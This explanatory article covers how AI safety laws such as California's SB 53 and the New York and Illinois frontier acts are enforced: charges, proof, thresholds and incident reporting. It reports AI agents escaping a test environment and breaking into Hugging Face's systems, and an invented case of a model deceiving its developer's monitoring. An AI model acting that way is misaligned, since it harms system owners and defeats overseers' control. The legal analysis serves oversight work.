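# Enforcing safety rules on AI developers: how violations are charged, proved and punished

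## What is a violation charge, and who can bring one against an AI developer?

A violation charge is a public authority's formal accusation that a named party broke a stated legal duty. Regulators and prosecutors have long brought such charges against airlines, power companies and laboratories, but charges against companies that build advanced AI are much newer. For years those companies wrote their own safety policies, and no American regulator had a specific power to fine them for ignoring those policies. California created that power with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. State officials have also turned to older, broader laws, including consumer protection statutes and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the safety or rights of a community. California's attorney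 general relied on such older laws when he sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

SB 53 applies to developers of the AI models trained with the most computing power. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's full text in the online archive AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained such a model or begun to, and a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

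Every large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework sets out how the company tests its models for catastrophic risks, what level of capability it treats as dangerous and which safeguards it then applies. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The company must also comply with its published framework, which makes promises it once made voluntarily legally binding.

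### Administrative, civil and criminal charges

A government agency both brings an administrative charge and makes the first decision on it. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, the commissioners issue a complaint when they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. An administrative law judge then hears the case in a proceeding much like a trial (FTC, 2025). Either side can appeal to the full Commission, and a company that loses there can go to a federal court of appeals.

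In a civil case, the authority goes to court from the start. It may ask for a civil penalty, which is money paid to the state without a criminal conviction. It may also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, or disgorgement, an order to give up the profits of unlawful conduct. A prosecutor brings criminal charges, which can end in a conviction, with a fine for a company and possibly prison for a person.

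The kind of charge determines how strong the proof must be. Civil courts ordinarily require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the accusation is more likely true than not, and American agencies generally apply the same test in their own hearings. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence makes it about 70 per cent likely that a developer's managers knew of a breach, a civil court should find that they knew, but a criminal jury should acquit.

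The clear and convincing evidence standard falls between these two and requires showing that a claim is highly probable. California's legislators used it in SB 53's whistleblower protections. An employee who says her employer punished her for a protected disclosure must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same step for legitimate reasons even without the disclosure.

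### The possible enforcers

State attorneys general have been the most active so far. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53, but attorneys general in other states have used consumer protection law. By the time California sued OpenAI, at least eight other states had cases against the company over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

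The FTC relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The ban is broad, but a first offence normally leads only to an order to stop. The FTC can seek penalties from a company that violates a final order, knowingly breaks one of the agency's trade rules, or knowingly engages in a practice the agency has already condemned in someone else's case. Even then, it has to ask a federal court to impose them. An AI developer that misled the public about its safeguards could therefore lose its first case and pay no penalty under this ban.

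The US Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and represents the federal government in many civil suits. The FTC cannot prosecute crimes, so it passes evidence of them to the Justice Department. In Europe the main enforcer is the European Commission, the EU's executive, which supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can fine a company without going to court, and the company can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

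### What a charge contains

Every charge has to identify the accused, the duty, the act or omission that broke the duty, and the date. It also has to name the remedy the authority wants and, if the law requires a state of mind, allege one. A notice of violation is a regulator's written statement of the rule broken, the facts and the response required. The invented example below sets out the elements of a charge against an imaginary company that reported an incident late.

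Suppose Larkspur Models, Inc., a large frontier developer, receives a notice alleging that it reported a critical safety incident late. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code requires a frontier developer to report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the notice, Larkspur's staff discovered on 2 March 2026 that a frontier model had deceived the company's monitoring system, outside any test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a manner that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The report was due on 17 March, but Larkspur filed it on 9 April, 23 days late. The section specifies no state of mind, and the notice alleges none. The Attorney General intends to seek a civil penalty of up to $1,000,000, and Larkspur may respond in writing within 30 days.

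SB 53 does not require the attorney general to send such a letter before going to court. Larkspur could contest almost every line of the letter. All frontier developers have to report incidents, but the penalty section, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), covers only large ones. If Larkspur had earned $400 million in the previous year, it would not count as large and the penalty would not apply. The company could also dispute when it discovered the incident, which is when the 15 days for reporting begin. It could argue that its engineers saw some odd logs on 2 March but did not understand them until the 30th, so the report was on time. And since the amount depends on the severity of the violation, Larkspur could admit the delay and argue that $1 million is far too much.

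Real complaints have the same parts but are longer. Florida's civil complaint against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, has ten counts and is more than 80 pages long. The state is suing five OpenAI corporate entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages, an injunction and disgorgement.

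### States of mind

Lawyers grade fault by what the accused knew or intended, because most people think it is worse to break a rule on purpose than by oversight. The usual American reference is the *Model Penal Code*, published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Code is a model for legislatures and does not bind courts by itself. It has four grades of fault, and strict liability ranks below them because it requires no proof of fault. Larkspur's late report could fall under any of these five categories.

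| State of mind | Meaning | How Larkspur's report came to be late |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The accused wants to do the forbidden thing or cause the result | An executive holds the report back so that a product launch can go ahead before officials hear of the incident |
| Knowledge | The accused is aware of the facts, or practically certain of the result, whether or not they want it | The head of compliance sees that an internal review will run past the deadline, and lets it run |
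| Recklessness | The accused consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A manager realises that the incident may well be reportable and puts off asking the lawyers until next month |
| Negligence | The accused fails to notice a substantial risk that they should have noticed | The engineer who found the incident assumes that a colleague will report it, and the company has given nobody the job |
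| None (strict liability) | The breach is enough | Staff send the report on day 14, but an outage at an email provider delays it until day 16 |

Under the Code, recklessness and negligence both require a gross deviation from proper conduct, so an ordinary slip would not count as criminal negligence. If a criminal statute does not specify a level of fault, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. An executive who declines to check a fact can still be found to have known it if they were aware of a high probability that it was true, unless they actually believed it was false. Ignorance of the rule is generally not a defense. A failure to act can create liability only if the law imposed a duty to act, as the reporting section would in Larkspur's case.

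State of mind can matter in civil cases too. The FTC can collect penalties for breaking a trade rule only if the company knew, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and prohibited by the rule. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exception for late reports.

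An authority that is unsure what it can prove may allege several grades of fault at once. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs accuses Altman of "reckless and willful" conduct in a complaint that also claims negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. If the state cannot show what Altman knew, it can fall back on the claims that require less proof.

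### From inquiry to judgment

Enforcement usually starts with an inquiry that isn't made public, and the FTC keeps most of its investigations confidential at this stage. Inquiries into AI developers have been more visible. For instance, Alabama's attorney general openly subpoenaed OpenAI after its AI agents left a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. He was investigating whether OpenAI's controls and oversight had violated state consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala (2026), *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

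The next stage is the demand for information. The FTC reached it in October 2026, when it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Journalists called them subpoenas, but a civil investigative demand can require more than a subpoena does. The recipient may have to write reports and answer questions as well as hand over existing documents and give testimony. A company that objects can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing the news site Axios, reported that the agency wanted marketing materials as well as documents on incidents and safeguards. That makes sense for a deception case, in which investigators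 have to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew.

If the evidence looks strong enough, the authority notifies the company of the accusations in a notice or draft complaint, and the two sides usually negotiate. Most cases, civil and criminal, end before trial. In an FTC settlement, the company signs a consent agreement without admitting liability, accepts a final order and gives up its right to have a court review it. The public normally has 30 days to comment before the Commission decides whether to make the order final. After that, each violation of the order exposes the company to a civil penalty, so a settlement that costs little at first can become expensive. In criminal cases, prosecutors can use a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge and later drop it if the company meets set conditions. Settlements save both sides time and reduce their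 risk, but they also give courts fewer chances to rule on what a new law such as SB 53 means.

These steps usually follow this order, but they don't have to. California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in October 2026 and had sued the company by 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and filed a civil suit in June. In September, he asked the civil court in a new filing to restrain the company's development work, according to Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026).

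### Why private groups can sue but rarely collect penalties

Private parties can also sue a developer, though their lawsuits are not violation charges in the sense used here. The obvious plaintiff is the victim, who can seek damages. Hugging Face was the victim of the July incident, but it indicated that it would not take legal action. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI instead in late September 2026. It alleged a breach of California's anti-hacking statute and sued under the Unfair Competition Law, the state's general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. LASST said that, to its knowledge, no AI system had hacked LASST itself, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

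To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff such as LASST must show that it suffered an injury and lost money or property. Presumably to meet this requirement, LASST claimed that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. LASST wants a court order that would bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computer systems without permission and make the company change its development practices. It could not have asked for civil penalties, which only public prosecutors can recover under this law.

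SB 53 makes a similar distinction. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them or tries to silence them. They can obtain only injunctions and attorneys' fees under the Act, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). The Act still allows them to seek remedies under other laws.

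The restriction exists because a penalty punishes a wrong against the public, while damages repay a person for a loss. Legislators generally want an official who answers to the public to decide when to seek a penalty. They also worry that private plaintiffs would sue over trivial breaches if each breach were worth a fixed sum. Some American statutes let a private person sue for a penalty on the government's behalf and keep a share of it, but SB 53 does not. If California's attorney general decides not to act on a late report, nobody else can collect the $1 million.

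## How must a safety rule be written so that a breach can be charged?

Larkspur's late report was easy to charge because the law set a deadline. Most safety duties are harder to state exactly. Suppose legislators want developers to stop AI models from entering other people's computer systems during testing, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026. They could prescribe a specific measure, require a result, make each developer write and follow its own plan, or forbid testing without a licence. Their choice determines what an enforcer must prove and how a developer could comply on paper without making anyone safer. The table shows an invented version of this duty in each form.

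| Form | The duty | What an enforcer would have to prove | How a developer could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed measure | A developer shall test frontier models only on computers with no live internet connection | A frontier model ran in a test on a connected computer | It classes a risky test as ordinary internal use, which the rule does not cover |
| Required result | A developer shall ensure that no model under test enters an outside system without the owner's permission | The developer's model entered the system during a test, and the owner had not agreed | It keeps few records of what its models do, so that breaches rarely come to light |
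| Own plan | A developer shall publish a plan for containing models under test, and shall follow it | The plan made a definite promise, and the developer departed from it | It promises only "appropriate" containment, or rewrites the plan before a test that would break it |
| Licence | No developer shall test a frontier model without a licence from the agency | The developer had no licence, or broke one of its conditions | It files every document the licence requires while its engineers work around the controls |

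A rule that prescribes a specific measure is the simplest to enforce, since network records alone might show whether the developer complied, but it becomes outdated quickly. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI argued that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, but it tied that view to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. It had also concluded from the July incident that nobody should rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) as the only protection. A statute that prescribed only isolation would therefore have required too little, and a developer that obeyed it would have had a good defense.

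A rule that requires a result leaves the method to the developer, which knows its own systems best. After the July incident, a prosecutor with such a rule would have had to show only that OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, whatever the quality of OpenAI's controls. But prosecutors cannot bring a charge until something has gone wrong, which is a serious weakness in a rule meant to prevent catastrophes. The rule also punishes a developer even if it took every known precaution. Legislators can soften it by requiring only reasonable care, but then each side will call experts to say what a reasonable developer would have done.

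If developers had a duty to follow their own plans, the July incident would be a breach only if OpenAI had made a promise that its staff failed to keep. Under a licensing rule, most of the work comes before the test, when the developer has to convince an agency that its controls are good enough. Proving a breach afterwards can be as easy as showing that the developer had no licence. But licensing requires an agency with enough experts to judge applications, and it delays every developer that has to wait for an answer.

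### Thresholds for deciding who must obey

All four forms need a threshold that determines which developers must obey. A vague threshold gives an accused developer the extra defense that the law never applied to it.

Legislators favor computing power as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an investigator can later check it against the company's records. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's figure, but regulators can also consider other measures, such as test results and the number of business users. A fixed threshold can become outdated. Mondaq (2025) cited a projection that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030, so the law may eventually cover many models that are no longer exceptional. Training is also becoming more efficient, so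 a developer may eventually be able to build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

Revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a small company can build a powerful model. Business groups made this point about SB 53, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A revenue test alone would also catch huge companies that only experiment with AI. SB 53 avoids that problem by combining revenue with computing power. However, it uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company could release a frontier model before it counts as large. Inflation will also gradually lower the real value of the $500 million threshold.

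A capability threshold tracks the actual danger most closely, but capability is hard to measure. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national rules based on capability that would apply only to a handful of leading laboratories. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say what the first limit should be, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the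 scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

This would be a serious problem in court, because the state's main evidence that a developer had crossed a perplexity limit might be a number the developer had calculated itself. Capability limits can also reward companies for testing less, since less thorough testing is less likely to reveal that a model has crossed the limit. A capability limit doesn't become obsolete when training gets cheaper, but somebody has to keep replacing the tests as models outgrow them.

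Because every threshold becomes outdated, the experts who advised California recommended a way to update both the threshold values and what they measure. Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, starting in 2027, and the legislature has to enact them. This gives developers a stable rule, but the definitions will probably lag behind the technology.

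### California's turn from safety duties to disclosure

California first tried to impose safety duties directly through SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that used 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers to have cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down before they began training. It would also have required them to take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked their compliance.

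The bill prescribed specific measures and also imposed a softened duty to achieve a result, and the two would have led to very different cases. Whether a developer could shut down its system is mostly a question of fact. But experts still disagree about whether a given model poses an "unreasonable" risk, and a court would have had little established practice to use as a comparison. A developer could not, however, have escaped either duty by promising less.

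Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of those models. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. His veto message still called for consequences that were "clear and enforceable". Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and Wiener drew on their work for SB 53. The new bill relied on disclosure and frameworks that developers write themselves instead of direct safety duties. The committee said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for those disclosures.

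The amendments of 5 September 2025 narrowed SB 53 further, partly by adding the good-faith exemption for false statements. Suppose Larkspur announces that its models cannot leave their test environment, and this turns out to be false. If its safety chief believed the claim and had recent test results to support it, the company has not broken the law. If she believed it but had never looked at the results, the exemption does not apply, because the statement also had to be reasonable. A prosecutor who can prove that a statement was false will therefore still need evidence of what the company knew and checked before making it.

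Another amendment limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, as does loss of control over a model. If thieves copy Larkspur's most dangerous model and nobody gets hurt, the company generally does not have to report it. The state loses a possible charge and, more importantly, an early warning. The category in Larkspur's late report, a model that deceives its developer, does not require an injury, but a prosecutor will probably need expert evidence to prove that catastrophic risk increased.

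Other changes removed possible sources of evidence. The legislature dropped independent audits, which were due to begin in 2030, so the attorney general will not have an auditor's report to compare with a developer's claims. It also dropped whistleblower protections for contractors. Outside testers and auditors may see a breach before any official does, but they would risk more than an employee by reporting it. Developers no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use internally. They instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, which journalists and researchers cannot check against the company's public statements.

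The amendments also cut the maximum penalty and reduced the number of possible defendants by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. A further exemption covers risks from information already publicly available in a substantially similar form. A developer whose model helped someone build a weapon could argue that the person might have found the same instructions elsewhere.

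Business groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could seek a penalty. They wanted enforcement to focus on material failures because they considered $1 million excessive for a paperwork error. The legislature did not add the correction period. If it had, Larkspur could have filed its report 23 days late without penalty.

### The case for flexible rules, and the main objection

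The best argument for letting developers write their own frameworks is that nobody yet knows enough to write a lasting technical standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that companies began adopting such frameworks voluntarily in 2023 and expected to revise them as they learned more about the risks. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If California had copied OpenAI's old rules into a statute, every developer would have had to follow them until the legislature amended it.

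The industry has no agreed standard that legislators could adopt instead. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to form a standards body by early 2027. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it relied on disclosure rather than technical mandates like those in SB 1047. The company also argued that competition could tempt developers to weaken their voluntary commitments unless the law required all of them to disclose.

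The objection is that the accused writes the standard a court will judge it by. Prosecutors can check whether a company kept a promise to keep every model under test off the internet, but they have very little to check if a competitor promised only "appropriate safeguards", so the careful company takes on more legal risk than the vague one. SB 53 limits this problem by listing subjects that every framework must address and by requiring developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but it doesn't specify how strong a safeguard must be.

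OpenAI's documents show how a company can separate its legal commitments from the rest of its safety work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and Europe. The document covers models that the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". OpenAI kept a separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and this includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The company decided which practices to put in the legal document, which may be a sensible way to organise compliance and doesn't show that it is trying to evade the law. But a prosecutor who wanted to enforce the other practices would probably have to rely on a broader law, such as a ban on deception.

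Lehane conceded in September 2026 that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, and he called for public standards and independent verification. Because technical standards are immature, there is good reason to let developers choose their methods, but much less reason to let them choose how much risk the public should bear. A statute could set a few minimum requirements, such as a named person with the power to stop any test, and leave the engineering to the company. Every developer would then have to make at least some promises that prosecutors could charge it with breaking.

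### Proposals for licences and powers to block a model

A licence would take the final decision away from the developer. Nuclear regulators have long worked this way, but AI companies disagree about whether governments should approve their models. When OpenAI proposed international technical standards in September 2026, it said they were not meant to be a system of licensing, mandatory pre-release review or model approval, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

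Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined five principles for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests, and a company that passed them would remain liable for harm under ordinary tort law, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

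A power to block is weaker than a licence because training is legal until the agency objects. The prosecutor has to prove that the agency issued a valid order and that the company disobeyed it, whereas training without a licence is illegal from the start and the prosecutor only has to show that the agency hadn't approved it. If an agency with only a power to block is slow or short of staff, a dangerous project can go ahead without anyone breaking the rule. The waiting period would be much easier to enforce because it depends on dates, provided the law defines which models count as powerful and what counts as developing a successor.

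OpenAI moved closer to this position on the same day, when it proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing shared capability thresholds (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It did not say how the limits would be enforced. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban AI that is, in Casar's words, "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would still need a threshold, because a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular system was too powerful. None of these ideas was close to becoming federal law at the end of November 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January.

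### Proposals to require a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from other safety-critical industries, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Unlike a framework, which describes what a company generally does, a safety case has to justify a decision about a specific system. Anthropic considers a guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, but it wants an argument that others can check and that ideally puts a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

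On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted.

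*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account by 卜, describes the procedure in more detail. After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the evidence. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security weakness, the company must start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

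These are OpenAI's own guidelines, and the people with a veto all work for OpenAI. If a legislature made the guidelines compulsory, an enforcer could easily prove that a company had started a run without a safety case or had ignored a veto. It would be much harder to prove that a completed safety case was too weak, because the court would have to choose between competing technical arguments. The dissent report could help, because a company could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen a failure if an employee had warned about it in writing. But employees might write more cautiously if they knew a prosecutor could read their dissent, so a legislature that wanted honest reports would also have to decide when prosecutors could use them.

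## Which breaches can be charged under the laws now on the books?

California, New York and Illinois, the three American states with a frontier AI law, require developers to publish documents, report incidents, avoid false claims about catastrophic risk and follow their own frameworks. None of the three requires developers to write a safety case. Only California's law was in force at the beginning of December 2026. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

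### Four chargeable breaches in California

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a false statement that the law prohibits, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

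Failure to produce a required document is the easiest of these breaches to prove. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects a framework must cover, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased model weights. A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, while large ones must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule and notify the Office in writing.

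Larkspur could publish a framework and still break the law, because the document has to be "compliant". If the framework left out the security of Larkspur's weights, the attorney general could prove the omission from its website alone. A single vague paragraph on weight security would be much harder to charge, since the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. Larkspur could also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It would have to describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, so a court could later check whether the redactions were necessary.

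The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, or about how a developer manages it, isn't limited to the required documents, so a false statement in an advertisement or interview could also be charged. Large developers are also barred from making false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company that breaks its framework and then claims in a transparency report to have followed it could face two charges. It could defend the claim as honest and reasonable under the good-faith exemption, but that exemption doesn't cover the breach of the framework.

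To charge a developer with breaking its framework, the state must prove what the framework required on the day of the alleged breach. That can be unclear during the 30 days a developer has to publish a material change. Suppose Larkspur drops a testing requirement on 1 June, deploys a model without the test on 5 June and publishes the change on 30 June. The framework on its website still required the test on 5 June, but Larkspur would argue that the new version already applied. SB 53 doesn't specify which version counts, so the attorney general would want internal records showing when Larkspur made the change.

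This charge also would generally not cover a broken promise about harms short of catastrophe, such as a chatbot's effect on a distressed user, because the legislature defined a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. Section 22757.15 sets no penalty for some of the Act's duties. For example, large developers must review their frameworks every year, but the section doesn't list a missed review among the breaches.

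The section also does not say what counts as a single violation. Larkspur's report was 23 days late, which could in theory be one violation or 23. One is the more natural reading, because the legislature did not provide for a daily penalty. But the legislature did instruct courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives the attorney general some help where the wording is unclear.

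### Which incidents a California developer must report

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

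Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. The possible harm must exceed the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, and it must come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

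Many serious events therefore go unreported without anyone breaking the law. If one of Larkspur's agents broke into a supplier's computers and did $40 million of damage without hurting anyone, Larkspur would probably have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the company's monitoring and shown increased catastrophic risk. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gave a state agency until 16 November to make recommendations on several ideas, including wider reporting of loss-of-control events, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

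Larkspur missed the ordinary 15-day deadline. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has only 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency. SB 53 doesn't specify which authority, so a company that called the wrong one could still argue that it had complied. Incomplete information is a weaker excuse for delay, because developers may amend a report after filing it.

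The Office of Emergency Services can also designate an equivalent federal rule or guidance document that developers may follow instead of meeting SB 53's reporting duties. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. The state's attorney general could then seek a penalty, even if the standard is a guidance document that would not normally be binding.

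SB 53 leaves older laws in place, so the attorney general can still sue over unfair competition or public nuisance, as he did in OpenAI's case. Private plaintiffs may also try to use the Act indirectly. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that California's Act, unlike the New York and Illinois frontier laws, does not expressly deny private parties a right to sue over violations. The Unfair Competition Law generally lets a plaintiff base a claim on a breach of another statute, so a rival that lost customers because of a developer's false safety claims might ask for an injunction. The developer would reply that the legislature wanted only the attorney general to enforce these duties, and a court could reject either argument.

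### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follow California's law closely. They use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and list the same four kinds of incident. The table below shows the main differences, taken from the two acts.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
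|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Duty to publish and follow a framework | From the start | From the start | From 1 January 2028 |
| Duty to hire an independent auditor | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer becomes large if that is later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, or from learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief |
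| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary incident report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
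| Penalty for operating without a disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

The wording of the 72-hour rule matters as much as its length. Larkspur's best defense in California was that its engineers saw odd logs on 2 March but did not understand them until 30 March. If a court accepted this, the report would be due on 14 April, and Larkspur's filing on 9 April would be on time. If the same events happened in Illinois in 2027, the court would ask whether the logs gave the company enough facts for a reasonable belief on 2 March. If they did, the report was due on 5 March and was 35 days late. Even if the 72 hours began on 30 March, the report would be a week late.

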